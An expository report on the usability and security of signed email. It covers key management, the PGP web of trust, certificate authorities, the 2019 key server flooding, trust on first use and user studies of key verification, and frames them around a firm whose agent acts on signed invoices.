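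But people can use keys without understanding them if the software manages the keys for them. FlowCrypt, which uses PGP keys as Mailvelope does, made a key pair in a few clicks and looked for recipients' keys automatically. Participants in the tests by Reuter and colleagues had almost no trouble with it, and they found pEp even easier. *A Comparative Usability Study of Key Management in Secure Email* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of managing keys: shared passwords, a public directory of keys, and a system that derives each person's public key from their identity. All three had the potential to work, according to the summary in *Secure Email* (Reuter, Boudaoud and colleagues, 2020).

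No interface has taught novices how keys work in an hour, and the successful programs didn't try to. That is a more accurate version of Garfinkel's complaint than saying no interface can make public keys usable, which seems too pessimistic. Hiding the keys gets rid of the confusion, but somebody still has to decide whose key is whose. When FlowCrypt finds a key for Ruth's customer, Ruth is relying on FlowCrypt to find the right one.

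The interface explains more of the difficulty with signing than the key model does. The persistent mistake does not harm a signer, and nearly everyone could sign when the program had a button for it. But making the signature does not seem to be the main obstacle to adoption. Many mail programs have supported S/MIME for years and can sign with very little effort once the certificate is in place, yet only 2.8% of email carried a PGP or S/MIME signature at the German university that Stransky and colleagues studied.

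These tests provide little evidence about the work before and after the click. Whitten and Tygar watched people for 90 minutes, and Ruoti and colleagues for an hour at most, but a certificate takes a year or more to expire. Nobody in these experiments had to notice an expiry warning, find the CA's website again, or move a new key to a phone they had bought since setting up the old key. A useful experiment would give a few hundred people working certificates, leave them alone for 14 months, and then count how many could still sign.

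## Finding another person's key and checking whose it is

Ruth's signature is useful to a customer only if the customer has her public key and knows that it is hers. To check, the customer's bookkeeper, Omar, could ask Ruth to email him the key, then phone her and compare the fingerprint she reads out with the one on his screen. He has to call a number he already had, because a fraudster would put their own number in the email. He also has to know her voice. The wiki of GnuPG, a free program that does the cryptography for many PGP mail tools, advises people who might not recognise the other person's voice to find a mutual friend who can introduce them.

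Checking keys by phone is fine for one supplier, but a firm with 40 suppliers, each with three people who sign email, would need 120 calls, plus another whenever one of those people got a new key. Omar can avoid most of these calls by relying on mutual acquaintances, a certificate authority (CA), or whoever runs a directory of keys.

### The web of trust

In the web of trust, the number of signatures on a key means little by itself, since a fraudster can make fifty keys and use them to sign another. Omar therefore has to tell his program whose signatures count, by giving each person full trust, marginal trust or none.

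By default, GnuPG treats Ruth's key as valid if any of these is true:

- Omar has signed it himself.
- One person he fully trusts has signed it.
- Three people he marginally trusts have signed it.

The signers' own keys must also be valid. The chain of signatures from Omar's key to Ruth's can have at most five steps, according to the manual text that Lebbing (2017) quotes in *Managing the WoT with GPG*. Omar can change all of these numbers.

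Suppose he has met Anna, Ben, Carla and Dan and signed their keys, so all four keys are valid. He knows Anna checks identities carefully, so he gives her full trust. He gives the other three marginal trust.

| Who has signed Ruth's key | What Omar's program concludes |
|---|---|
| Fifty strangers | Nothing |
| Ben and Carla | Marginally valid, one signature short |
| Ben, Carla and Dan | Valid |
| Anna | Valid |

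Now Ruth signs the key of Leo, a new colleague at Harrow Paper. Omar's program accepts Ruth's key because Anna signed it, but it doesn't accept Leo's, because Omar hasn't trusted Ruth to sign other people's keys. If he gives her full trust as a signer, the program accepts Leo's key too, through a three-step chain that includes Anna and Ruth.

PGP calls the two ratings validity and trust, which made this harder to follow. Trust in PGP's sense is how far Omar relies on Ruth to vouch for other people's keys. *Validating a PGP key without personal contact* offers an analogy in which a valid key is like a certificate, and a key that is both valid and trusted is like a certifying authority.

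PGP 5.0 displayed validity and trust ratings side by side for every key. Whitten and Tygar warned that both words also have everyday meanings, and that only a careful reader of the manual would learn that the program used trust ratings to set validity. Omar might mark Ruth as trusted because she is honest and pays attention to her invoices. This would authorise her to vouch for strangers' keys, and if she signed a key labelled with her bank's name without checking it, his program would accept it as valid.

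Whitten and Tygar predicted this problem from inspecting the program rather than observing it in users. But even people who studied the rule had trouble with it. One reader complained to GnuPG that its handbook required three marginally trusted signatures while the worked example needed only two. The person who replied defended the handbook, which does mention that the example uses different settings, but conceded that it was "somehow confusing". Klassen (2022) found that the last row of an example in the handbook omits a key that should be valid because the user signed it herself.

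The signatures people publish also don't include their private trust ratings, so *Rethinking OpenPGP PKI and OpenPGP Public Keyserver* calls the public network a "web of certificates" instead of a web of trust. OpenPGP does have a trust signature, which publicly recommends someone as an introducer. A firm could use one to have all its staff rely on a single company key that vouches for everyone else's, but it would in effect be running its own CA.

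### How few keys the web connects

Omar can use the web of trust only if a chain of signatures leads from his key to Ruth's. Researchers usually measure this by finding the largest set of keys in which every key leads to every other.

In January 1996, this set contained 3,100 keys, according to *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*. Only about a third of all published keys had a signature from any other key, and a sixth had two or more. *Trust transitivity in social networks* (2010) used a November 2009 snapshot of the key servers. Many keys had no signatures from anyone else, and the connections outside the largest set were too sparse to support any conclusions about trust along a chain. By the mid-2010s the set had grown to about 50,000 keys, little more than 1% of the nearly 4 million on the servers. By 2016, the share of keys with a signature from somebody else had fallen from a third to roughly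 15%, according to Braun and Oostveen.

These counts are generous in one respect, because they ignore PGP's rules. A chain might be eight steps long, or run through people Omar has never heard of and so has never rated. If there is only one chain, a single careless signer can make it unreliable, so Ulrich, Holz and colleagues looked for redundant paths as well as short ones in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (2011).

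The counts also make the web of trust look worse than it was because the servers were full of test keys and abandoned keys, which nobody had any reason to sign. The counts miss small groups whose members have all signed one another's keys but have no links to the outside, although such a web can work well for its members. GnuPG's *Building your web of trust* suggests that beginners start with one or two other people, and warns that checking the keys of anyone outside the circle can be awkward.

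PGP's web therefore worked best for people who could have checked one another's keys anyway, and did much less for strangers, who needed it more. Even the Debian project, a large group of volunteers who build a free operating system and know PGP far better than Omar does, found the web insufficient by itself. The project instead keeps a curated collection of its members' keys, which Wolf and González Quiroga describe in *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust*.

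### Certificate authorities

With S/MIME, Omar doesn't have to look for Ruth's key, because her certificate normally arrives with her signed email. His program then does the following:

1. It reads the certificate, which names the CA that issued it.
2. It uses that CA's public key to check the CA's signature on the certificate.
3. If the CA isn't on the program's list of accepted roots, it checks the certificate that a higher CA issued to this one, and carries on upwards until it reaches a root on the list.
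4. It checks that every certificate in the chain is in date and that nobody has revoked it. It also checks that every issuer had permission to issue certificates.
5. It compares the address in Ruth's certificate with the address on the email.

Without the permission check in step 4, Ruth could use her own certificate to issue a certificate in her bank's name, and the chain would still lead to a trusted root.

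Omar has probably never seen the list of roots, which came with his mail program or operating system. Relying on it is much easier than rating Ben and Carla, but he now depends on every CA on the list, because any of them can issue a certificate for Ruth's address. If one is careless, or a thief steals its private key, a false certificate can pass all five steps.

The system is least helpful when the chain ends at a CA that the program doesn't know. This must happen fairly often, since most of the certificates that Öndarö and colleagues collected had no link to a widely trusted root. Omar gets a warning that his program can't confirm who signed the message. If he ignores the signature, Ruth gained nothing by signing. If he adds her CA to the list, he accepts every certificate it issues, including any in his boss's name. If his program lets him accept Ruth's certificate alone, he still ought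 to phone her first to check its fingerprint.

A correct certificate can also mislead Omar. A fraudster who registers harrow-paper.example, with a hyphen, can get a genuine certificate for ruth@harrow-paper.example. The chain leads to an accepted root and the addresses match, so Omar has to notice the hyphen himself.

### Public key servers and the flooding of 2019

PGP users who wanted a stranger's key usually looked on a public key server. The FAQ for Wotsap, a program that finds chains of signatures between keys, describes getting someone's key this way as easy, but calls being sure it is the right one "the tricky part". The servers didn't check who was uploading a key, so anyone could upload one labelled "Ruth Marsh". Older servers also never deleted keys, so a search for her name might return her current key, one she had lost years ago and a fraudster's. Few of the volunteers in Whitten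 and Tygar's test questioned the keys they downloaded.

Omar was supposed to tell the keys apart by looking at who had signed them. To make this possible, the servers let anyone add a signature to anyone else's key without the owner's consent. Many servers accepted additions with any content at all, as Gillmor (2023) explains in *Abuse-Resistant OpenPGP Keystores*.

In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers took advantage of this by attaching huge numbers of junk signatures to the keys of two well-known PGP contributors: Hansen, who maintained GnuPG's FAQ, and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, who co-wrote the guide for makers of mail programs. Gillmor's *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* (2019) reports that his key acquired about 55,000 signatures and grew to 17 megabytes. Hansen's key received more than twice as many signatures. A key with its ordinary signatures takes up tens of kilobytes, according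 to Neal (2019), writing for Sequoia PGP.

Gillmor still had his private key and his signatures were still valid, but other people could no longer check them easily. GnuPG usually failed to import his key from the servers. On a computer that had the swollen key, checking his signature on a piece of software took 145 seconds of processor time, instead of the normal time of much less than one second.

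People had expected such an attack. More than a year earlier, somebody had put about 5,000 junk signatures on the key of Werner Koch, GnuPG's lead developer. But the operators couldn't just start filtering out junk, because the servers copied new entries from one another using a method that assumed they all had the same filters. Neal concluded that the attack couldn't be prevented without rebuilding the server software.

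The developers of the programs that used the servers responded instead. *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) told readers to stop using key servers, at least with GnuPG. On 9 July, Koch announced a new version of GnuPG in *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers* (2019) that, by default, ignored all signatures by other people on keys that came from a server. Koch acknowledged in a note on the change, included in Arch Linux's *Commit in gnupg/trunk* (2019), that this made the servers unusable for the web of trust.

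Anna could still sign Ruth's key and upload the signature, but Omar's program would now discard it. To receive it, he would have to change a setting he had probably never heard of, or get the signed key directly from Anna or Ruth. The web of trust had connected few keys even when signatures were easy to get, and after July 2019 most GnuPG users received them only if they took one of these steps.

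A different kind of server, keys.openpgp.org, was already available. It asks owners to confirm their addresses by email and shows only one key for each address, so Omar doesn't have to choose between three keys with Ruth's name on them. It also leaves out other people's signatures on a key unless the key's owner has approved them, which stops the flooding.

The confirmation email shows only that whoever uploaded the key could read Ruth's mail at the time. A thief with just Ruth's email password could make a new key, upload it and click the link in the confirmation email. The server would then show the thief's key in place of hers. Omar would be safe only if he already had Ruth's real key and his program remembered it.

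### Directories run by a domain or a provider

Harrow Paper can also publish its employees' keys. With Web Key Directory (WKD), Omar's program contacts the web server for harrowpaper.example and downloads the key listed for "ruth". Another method, DANE, puts the key in the internet's directory of names, next to the domain's other records. Sequoia PGP's *Web of Trust* explains that someone who publishes a key through WKD must control a web server for the domain, while someone who uses DANE must control the domain's records.

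This is often the right kind of evidence for business email. Omar may never have met Ruth, and he needs to know that Harrow Paper considers this key hers. An administrator can also remove the key on the day she leaves. However, the fraudster can set up an equally good directory for the false, hyphenated domain, and a dishonest administrator can publish a false key for Ruth.

A person with an account at a large webmail company can't do any of this without the company's help. Apple's messaging service, iMessage, is an example of how such help might work. *An Inconvenient Trust* (Bai, Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes how iMessage makes the private keys on each user's devices and uploads the public keys to a directory that Apple runs. A sender's device fetches the keys for all of the recipient's devices, so nobody has to copy a private key from a computer to a phone. Most users never learn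 that they have keys. But Apple, or somebody who can compel Apple, could put a false key in the directory.

A public log can expose that kind of cheating. In CONIKS, one design of this type, the provider regularly publishes a short digest computed from its whole directory. When Omar looks up Ruth's key, the provider has to prove that the key is in the directory that produced the digest. Ruth's program checks her entry the same way each time the provider publishes a digest, and warns her if the key isn't hers. Outside auditors compare digests so that the provider can't show Ruth a true directory and Omar a false one.

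The alarm comes after the false key has appeared. Bai and colleagues told people in their study to expect a delay of an hour or a day, and the delay worried ten of the 24 who heard about the idea. An AI agent that pays invoices as they arrive could send a lot of money to a fraudster in an hour. The log also protects only people who have software watching their entry, so if Ruth has never signed up, nobody will notice a false key in her name.

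### What users made of directories

Two experiments tested how ordinary people cope with key directories. Both were about encryption, where the sender looks up the recipient's key, but the lookup works the same way for signing.

Ruoti and colleagues compared shared passwords, a key directory and keys derived from email addresses, using three versions of a Gmail tool with the same interface. In the password version, senders had to tell the recipient the password themselves. The directory version made each user a key pair and uploaded the public key. In the version that derived keys from email addresses, a server made both keys. Forty-seven pairs of friends, mostly students, used all three versions to exchange tax details.

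| | Shared password | Key directory | Keys made by a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score out of 100 | 70.0 | 75.7 | 77.3 |
| Average time for the task | 10 min 22 s | 11 min 33 s | 9 min 30 s |
| Participants who understood what an attacker would need | 92% | 4% | 6% |

The directory scored more than twice as high as Mailvelope, whose users had to exchange keys themselves, but some of the difference must have come from the directory's better interface.

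Most participants, though, wrongly thought that anyone who broke into their Gmail account could read their encrypted messages. With the directory, an attacker would also have needed the private key on the user's computer. Someone who doesn't know that the key matters has little reason to protect it, or to worry when a correspondent's key changes.

Participants were split on which version they liked best. Slightly more preferred the one where a server made the keys, but the difference was not statistically significant. Having a server make the keys would be a poor choice for signing, because whoever runs the server could sign as Ruth.

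Bai and colleagues tested whether people would still accept a directory once they knew its weaknesses. They had 52 people try exchanging keys by hand in one system and registering with a directory in another. They also explained how an attacker could defeat each system. For example, the company running the directory could hand out a false key.

Participants found exchanging keys much more tedious, and several worried that they would make a mistake. Their worry seems justified. When asked to send their public key to a friend by any method they liked, 34 of them used the same email account that the encryption was supposed to protect. An attacker who controlled that account could have swapped the key on the way.

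Still, 48 of the 52 agreed that exchanging keys by hand protected their privacy, compared with 38 for the directory. People considered the directory good enough for many everyday purposes, but 27 said they would use the manual system and 23 the directory, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sixteen of the 27 would have reserved manual exchange for very private information, and nobody mentioned using it with a large group. People liked the directory for general email and for messages to many recipients. Of the 24 people who heard about public logs, 15 said they would use a directory that had one.

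Bai and colleagues left signing out because they considered it the hardest part of cryptography for non-experts to understand, so "good enough" here means good enough to keep a message private. If Omar encrypts a message with a false key, a stranger can read that message, but if he accepts a false key as Ruth's when checking signatures, the stranger can send him instructions in her name for as long as he believes the key is hers. A firm that lets an agent act on signed email therefore has more reason than these participants did to check keys by phone, at least for the few people who can instruct the agent to move money.

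### Telling people that a key is dead

Suppose a thief steals Ruth's laptop and gets hold of her private key. She can revoke the key, but the revocation has no effect on Omar until his program hears about it. With PGP, this takes several steps:

1. Ruth publishes the revocation certificate, for example on a key server.
2. Omar's program downloads a new copy of a key that he already has.
3. The program adds the revocation to its stored copy, and stops accepting Ruth's signatures.

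Each of these steps has gone wrong. When a user revoked a key, PGP 5.0 didn't send the revocation to the key server. Whitten and Tygar thought some users would assume it had, partly because of how the program worded its warning.

In the second step, Omar has no obvious reason to download Ruth's key again, since the copy he has works. The IT company inovex tells GnuPG users to refresh all their keys regularly, but also points out that the refresh command shows the server's operators every key the user has collected, and so whom the user probably writes to. Many PGP users care about privacy, which gives them a reason not to refresh.

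The third step failed for victims of the flooding, because a program that can't import a key can't receive its revocation either. The newer server caused a different problem. If Ruth hasn't confirmed her address there, the server will give out her revocation without her name or address. GnuPG treated a key without a name as invalid, so it refused to import the key or its revocation. The server's operators wrote a fix in June 2019, and several distributors of GnuPG adopted it, but GnuPG's own developers rejected it in March 2020. So whether Omar heard about the theft could depend on where he had downloaded GnuPG.

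S/MIME requires less of Omar. Ruth asks her CA to revoke her certificate, the CA adds it to a public record of revocations, and Omar's program can check that record whenever a signed email arrives. This works only if the program does check and can reach the CA. If the CA's server doesn't respond, the program has to either reject a message that is probably genuine or accept one that a thief may have signed.

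An expiry date limits the damage in both systems. If Ruth's key expires in December and Omar never hears about the theft, his program will stop accepting new signatures from the key in January anyway. But he also has to hear when she extends the life of a key that nobody has stolen, or his program will start rejecting her genuine email.

The OpenPGP standard lets Ruth give a reason when she revokes her key, and that reason determines how to treat the messages she has already signed. If she has merely replaced the key, her old signatures remain good. If someone has stolen it, they all become suspect, even those dated before the theft, because the thief can put any date on a signature.

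Finally, Ruth needs a new key, and everyone who had the old one has to get the new one and check it. Bai and colleagues asked their participants what they would do if they accidentally made their private key public. Most gave sensible answers, such as making a new pair and sending the public half to all their contacts. Four suggested changing the password that protected the private key, which doesn't help once somebody else has a copy. Another participant said "I will be overwhelmed" if her contacts kept losing their keys and sending her new ones.

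## Trusting a key on first use and noticing when it changes

Omar's mail program can also remember the key from the first signed email it receives from Ruth, without relying on introducers, authorities or directories. If her next email is signed with the same key, it probably came from the same person. This is called trust on first use, or key continuity, and Omar doesn't have to do anything unless the key changes.

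### The rule and its weak moments

When an email arrives, the program looks up the sender's address in its own records and follows a short set of rules:

| What arrives | Stored key for this address | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Signed email | None | Stores the key and marks the sender as new |
| Signed email | The same key | Accepts the signature |
| Signed email | A different key | Warns Omar, and keeps the old key until he decides |
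| Unsigned email | Any key | Points out that the signature is missing |
| Unsigned email | None | Treats it as ordinary mail |

Without the fourth rule, a fraudster could avoid the warning about a different key by leaving off the signature. A signature that fails its check should also count as missing, since anyone can attach an invalid one.

The method is weak at first contact and when a key changes. The first time someone writes, the program has nothing to compare the key with. If a fraudster writes to Omar as Ruth before Ruth does, the program stores the fraudster's key and then warns Omar when the real Ruth writes. When a key changes, the program detects the change but not its cause, so Omar gets the same warning whether Ruth has bought a new laptop or somebody is impersonating her.

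Most key changes are legitimate. Suppose Omar's firm has 120 correspondents who sign their email, and each gets a new key every two years, so he sees about 60 warnings a year. If a fraudster impersonates one of them using a new key once in ten years, about one warning in 600 is real, and Omar will be used to dismissing warnings.

There would be fewer warnings if Ruth could use her old key to vouch for her new one. PGP's developers have drafted a way for a key's owner to name its replacement. According to the notes of the March 2026 OpenPGP summit, a meeting of people who build PGP software, the text had been stable for six to nine months, but the draft needed two working implementations and had "half of one". The method also wouldn't help Ruth if her laptop died before she had named a replacement.

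### Experience with SSH

SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, is the best-known example of trust on first use. The first time a user connects to a computer, SSH shows the fingerprint of that computer's key and asks whether to continue. The user is supposed to get the correct fingerprint from the computer's administrator and compare the two. Hennig, Neef and Mayer observe in *Fix it* that users tend to accept whatever fingerprint appears.

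SSH responds much more forcefully when a stored key changes. Its warning, which Rackspace reproduces in its help pages, includes the line "IT IS POSSIBLE THAT SOMEONE IS DOING SOMETHING NASTY!" and a note that the key may simply have changed. With strict checking on, SSH won't connect until the user corrects the stored key.

Even a changed key doesn't seem to make people check. In *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (2011), Gutmann describes planning to test whether users would notice a false fingerprint that closely resembled the real one. For a baseline, he asked support staff at two large organisations, with several thousand computer-literate users, how many people had called or emailed to verify a server's key after it changed. The staff couldn't remember or find a single case in several years. Gutmann dropped the experiment because the verification rate was already zero and couldn't fall further.

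Staff memories and support records are rough evidence, and some users may have asked a colleague instead of contacting support. But if checking had been at all common, someone would probably have done so.

Gutmann also describes a tool that lets an attacker avoid the alarming changed-key message. Two versions of SSH used separate keys. The tool intercepts a connection and reports a different version from the one in use, so the victim's program finds no stored key and shows the mild first-contact prompt. An attacker who can choose between a first contact and a key change will prefer the first contact.

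A typing mistake can also lead a user to accept the wrong computer's key on first contact. In spinellis.gr's *Why Key Fingerprints are Important*, a user who admits he seldom checks fingerprints describes trying to log in to a computer at SourceForge, a site for software projects. He misspelled the address, answered "yes" to the question about the unknown key, and got a password prompt from the wrong computer.

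According to the summary of the dispute in Financial Cryptography (2008), SSH's defenders reply that users know a lot about the computers they connect to, including when a key should change, so accepting a key is an educated risk. This is plausible for an administrator who reinstalled the server that morning, but less so for Omar, who doesn't know when Ruth replaces her laptop.

Administrators can spare users the first check by publishing key fingerprints in DNS, the internet's directory of names, where SSH can look them up automatically. Hennig and colleagues found 10,462 German subdomains that did this, out of 26.5 million, and could reach an SSH server at 3,267 of them. Half of those had an insecure setup. In 437 cases the published fingerprints didn't match the server's keys, and in the other 1,201 the domain lacked the protection that stops outsiders from tampering with the record. They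 wrote to 518 domain owners about the problem, and only 27% fixed it.

### Three attacks on a political campaign

Garfinkel and Miller (2005) tested trust on first use for email in *Johnny 2*. They built a prototype called CoPilot for the mail program Outlook Express, using S/MIME signatures. It put a coloured border around each message:

- yellow when an address used a key for the first time
- green when the address used the same key again
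- red when the key had changed
- grey when the message had no signature

The 43 participants had never used secure email. They played members of a political campaign, much as in Whitten and Tygar's test, and had to keep the campaign's schedule secret. One group used the mail program without CoPilot, the second saw its coloured borders, and the third saw the borders and got a short briefing on what they meant.

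During the session, an attacker posing as colleagues asked for the schedule in three ways. In the changed-key attack, the message came from a colleague's usual address but was signed with a different key. In the new-identity attack, the attacker used a colleague's name with an address the participant had never seen, and signed with a key for that address. In the unsigned-message attack, the message appeared to come from a colleague's usual address but had no signature.

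| Share who sent the secret | No aid | Colours | Colours and briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed key | 71% | 64% | 13% |
| New identity | 79% | 50% | 60% |
| Unsigned message | 75% | 58% | 43% |

The colours did little against the changed key until somebody explained them. With groups of about 14, the difference between 71% and 64% is one person. In the third group, which was briefed, only two of 15 people sent the schedule. People apparently need to be told what a red border means, but they can learn it in a few minutes.

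The briefing helped much less with the new identity, and Garfinkel and Miller found no significant difference between the groups. CoPilot had no earlier key to compare, so it showed a yellow border, as it would for a genuine colleague writing for the first time. The border correctly marked the key as new, but participants needed to know whether the person using the address was really their colleague, which could not be determined from any record of past keys.

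CoPilot could detect when a known colleague's signature was missing, and fewer people fell for that attack. But 43% still sent the schedule after the briefing. A missing signature is easy to excuse, because people forget to sign or write from a device that doesn't have their key. The evidence for an improvement is also weaker than for the changed key, because a fall from 75% to 43% could be luck with only a dozen or so people in each group.

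Some participants encrypted the schedule before sending it to the attacker, hoping this would protect it. The attacker had the key, so encryption only kept everyone else from reading it.

Two smaller problems matter for anyone designing a trusted-author list. The mail program automatically added a stranger's key to the address book, which made the attacker look more credible. Participants seem to have taken the entry as a sign that somebody had approved him, although he had only sent an email. Two participants also revoked their trust in a key by accident because they misread a button.

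The test was also short, so nobody in it had spent months dismissing harmless red borders, as Omar would have by the time a real attack came. The 13% is therefore probably close to the best a warning can do.

### Changed keys in Signal

Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp brought trust on first use to far more people than email did, partly because the apps handle the keys themselves. Signal gets each contact's public key from the company's server, stores it, and reports any later change. Two users can also compare a safety number, which the app computes from both their keys. If the numbers match, nobody has substituted a false key. Studies of these key checks concern encryption, but users have to decide the same thing Omar does about a signature, which is whether the new key is really hers.

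In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan*, Schröder, Huber and colleagues (2016) tested how 28 computer science students responded to a changed key. Halfway through a chat, the researchers simulated a takeover of Signal's server and substituted a false key. They instructed the students to verify their chat partner and told them they could call him into the room.

Every student noticed something was wrong, because their messages stopped going through. Four accepted the new key without reading the warning, and eight never reached the screen for comparing keys. Only seven compared the keys correctly. Another 13 believed they had verified their partner when they hadn't, and six of those thought accepting the new key counted as verification.

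Even the seven who compared the keys correctly and saw that they didn't match disagreed about why. Three suspected some kind of attack and three thought that the app was malfunctioning. Signal showed them that verification had failed, but not what that meant or what to do next.

Wu, Gatrell and colleagues (2019), in *Something isn't secure, but I'm not sure how that translates*, tested three versions of the key-change warning that Signal used in different circumstances. They recruited 45 pairs, mostly young adults, and changed the keys between a conversation about lunch and one about holiday photos. When the app failed to deliver a message, 13 of 30 people thought their privacy was at risk, compared with 16 of 30 when it blocked the message and showed a banner, and 4 of 30 when it only added a line to the conversation saying that the safety number had changed.

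Some people thought that line was good news. One participant thought Signal changed the number every so often to make hacking harder, and concluded, "Oh, it's doing its job." Eleven people reported flipping a switch that marked the contact as verified, but none of them understood what it was for. Seven flipped it just to see what would happen, which cleared the warning.

Only five of the 45 pairs compared their safety numbers. Wu and colleagues argue that skipping the comparison can be sensible. Both people have to be available at the same time, most changes happen because somebody reinstalled the app, and little is lost if a stranger sees a few holiday photos. Some participants who noticed the warning gave that last reason for ignoring it. The results might therefore understate how carefully people would behave if money were involved.

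Wu and colleagues then redesigned the warnings. They renamed the comparison a "privacy check", told people in advance what it would require, and explained what a match or a mismatch meant. More people performed the check and understood its purpose. Explanation helped, as it had in *Johnny 2*, but participants kept relying on their own precautions, such as not sending anything sensitive.

### Comparing two numbers

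In principle, comparing fingerprints or safety numbers would protect people both when they first accept a key and when it changes. Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Is that you, Alice?*, measured how many pairs of people could do this in WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. One member of each pair had to send the other a credit card number, after making sure they were messaging the right person and nobody else could read the messages.

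The first 12 pairs learned about possible threats but not about comparing keys. Averaged over the three apps, 14% of attempts succeeded. Most pairs instead tried to recognise each other through video calls or questions that only a friend could answer. This is a sensible way to detect an impostor who makes up the answers, but it doesn't detect an impostor who secretly passes messages between two real friends.

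Another 24 pairs first read slides explaining that they needed to see the same key as their partner, and their success rate was 79%. The rate was highest with Viber, at 96%, probably because the app started a phone call and showed both people what to read out. Finding and completing the check took about 11 minutes on average. That is acceptable for checking a supplier who sends large invoices, but Omar would need about 22 hours to check all 120 correspondents.

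The form of the check also affects how many people complete it successfully. Vaziripour and colleagues cite a test of the app ChatSecure by Assal and others, in which 20% of 20 participants succeeded with a fingerprint, 30% with a code to scan and 85% with a shared secret. But a shared secret is little help with a stranger, because the two people must already have one or be able to agree on one safely.

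Making the number longer may not add security either. A longer number is harder for an attacker to imitate, but *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023), a study with 162 participants, found that people made more security-critical errors with longer numbers. It concluded that the long numbers in Signal and WhatsApp protect people less than their designers assume.

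At the March 2026 summit, one PGP developer said the average user would never compare fingerprints, and another admitted that he never checked anything, even in Signal. The developers still wanted to keep the check for people who need it, such as investigative journalists, but they couldn't agree on whether to show the fingerprint as digits, words or a code to scan.

### Autocrypt and pEp

Autocrypt and pEp apply trust on first use to encrypted email. Both generate a user's keys automatically and send the public key with ordinary mail. With pEp, two people who want more certainty can compare a list of ordinary words computed from their keys, which is easier to read over the phone than a string of digits.

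Autocrypt goes further than Signal in sparing its users decisions. Ruth's program puts her public key in a hidden header of every email she sends. When one of her emails arrives, Omar's program does the following:

1. It ignores the key information if the email is older than the last one that carried a key.
2. Otherwise, it updates the date when it last saw an email from Ruth.
3. If the email has no key, it stops there.
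4. If there is a key, it stores that key in place of the old one.

The program doesn't check whether the new key matches the old one, so Omar gets no warning. If a fraudster manages to send him an email from Ruth's address with a false key in the header, his program will store it. Ruth's next email will restore her key, and Omar won't notice either change.

This is deliberate. Autocrypt's first version defends only against people who passively collect email, and its designers wanted to avoid warnings that users can't act on. countermitm's *Securing communications against network adversaries* points out that an attacker who can alter messages can replace the headers automatically. For encryption, this approach is defensible because the usual alternative is no encryption at all. It would be a poor basis for accepting signed instructions, since anyone who got one forged email past the filters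 could replace the author's key.

Autocrypt doesn't flag missing signatures either, but under *Optional per-peer state* it allows a program to count how many of a person's emails arrived with and without a key header. A similar count of signatures would let Omar's program show him that Ruth had signed 212 of her last 214 emails, which is more informative than a grey border.

PGP's developers have a more direct proposal, called Expect Signed, in which a sender announces that recipients should expect signed email until a certain date. Automatic replies would need an exception. The minutes of OpenPGP's interim summit in September 2025 record no progress on a prototype, and in March 2026 the developers put the draft on hold because they want to wait for a new signature format. *Unobtrusive End-to-End Email Signatures* (Gallagher, Gillmor and Engert, 2026) describes this format, which older mail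 programs should display without strange attachments. A missing signature won't mean much until people can sign all their email without annoying anyone.

Autocrypt is still alive, but few people maintain the original specification. Since June 2024, its project page has described them as "a loose set of people." *Autocrypt v2 OpenPGP Certificates and Transferable Secret Keys* (Gillmor, Krekel and Ziegelmayer, 2026) is a draft of a second version, last revised in July 2026, that no standards group had adopted by then. It aims to protect messages from future quantum computers and to make deleted messages unrecoverable. Krekel told the March summit that it doesn't deal with the link between a key and an address, so it leaves both weak moments unchanged.

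pEp was not among the 16 projects listed at that summit. Absence from one meeting is weak evidence, but the current work on automatic keys for PGP email seems to be happening elsewhere, at Thunderbird, Proton and Delta Chat.

These projects disagree about when to trust a first key. Thunderbird currently makes the user accept each key by hand. Kai Engert, who works on its encryption, wants it to accept some keys automatically, but only with evidence from a third party, such as a key server that has confirmed the address. He would not extend this to a key that arrived through Autocrypt alone, because an attacker could have sent it. Proton's representative said that Proton uses any key it finds.

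Delta Chat, a messaging app that runs over email, has given up on tying keys to addresses. According to Krekel, who spent about ten years on the problem, users never understood why they had two identities, an address and a key. In Delta Chat the key is now the identity, and a message with a different key starts a different conversation.

This removes the changed-key warning, because a contact's key can't change, but anyone using a new key then appears as a new contact. In *Johnny 2*, 13% of briefed participants fell for an attack that used a changed key and 60% for one that used a new identity, so an attacker may prefer to appear as a new contact called Ruth who says she has lost her phone. Another developer at the summit objected that he wants to communicate with a particular person, and he can't tell from a key who that is.

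### Known authors and strangers

When Omar already deals with an author, seeing the same key each time is useful evidence. If he has paid twenty of Ruth's signed invoices and received the paper each time, he can be fairly confident that her key belongs to someone who handles Harrow Paper's accounts, even if he has never checked its fingerprint. If a thief who has only her email password then asks for payment to a new bank account, the email will be signed with a different key or not signed at all. With trust on first use, Omar's software can detect this without a certificate authority or a phone call, but the warning only helps if somebody acts on it.

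Trusting a key on first use and watching for changes does not protect against the fraudster with the hyphenated domain. That fraudster's key is new, as any real supplier's once was, and later emails will match it. A patient fraudster can send several harmless signed emails before asking for money, and a program that treats a long history as proof of identity will make the request look more credible.

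An agent's trusted-author list should therefore record whether a key has been seen before separately from what its owner is allowed to do, so that a stranger can't gain permissions by writing often. The software around the agent can also refuse a changed key every time, which the people in these studies did not do. But then, after Ruth buys a new laptop, her invoices will go unpaid until Omar or a colleague phones her to check the new key.

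## What recipients make of a signature

When a signed email from Ruth arrives, Omar's program checks the signature and shows him the result, usually as a small icon or a line of text above the message. Omar still has to notice it, understand it and decide what difference it makes. Ordinary mail programs show nothing as conspicuous as the coloured borders in *Johnny 2*. The best evidence on whether people notice comes from a group of online sellers who received signed email for over a year without any announcement.

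### Amazon's signed invoices

In June 2003, Amazon started signing the tax invoices it emailed to sellers in Europe, using S/MIME and a certificate from VeriSign, a well-known certificate authority. It didn't sign its email to American sellers, so Garfinkel and his colleagues could compare the two groups. In August 2004 they surveyed 470 sellers, 93 from the European group. Garfinkel describes the findings in his doctoral thesis, *Design Principles and Patterns for Computer Systems* (2005).

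The survey asked, "What kinds of email have you received?" and allowed multiple answers. The European group had been getting signed invoices, but only 33% ticked digitally signed email. Among the Americans, 20% did.

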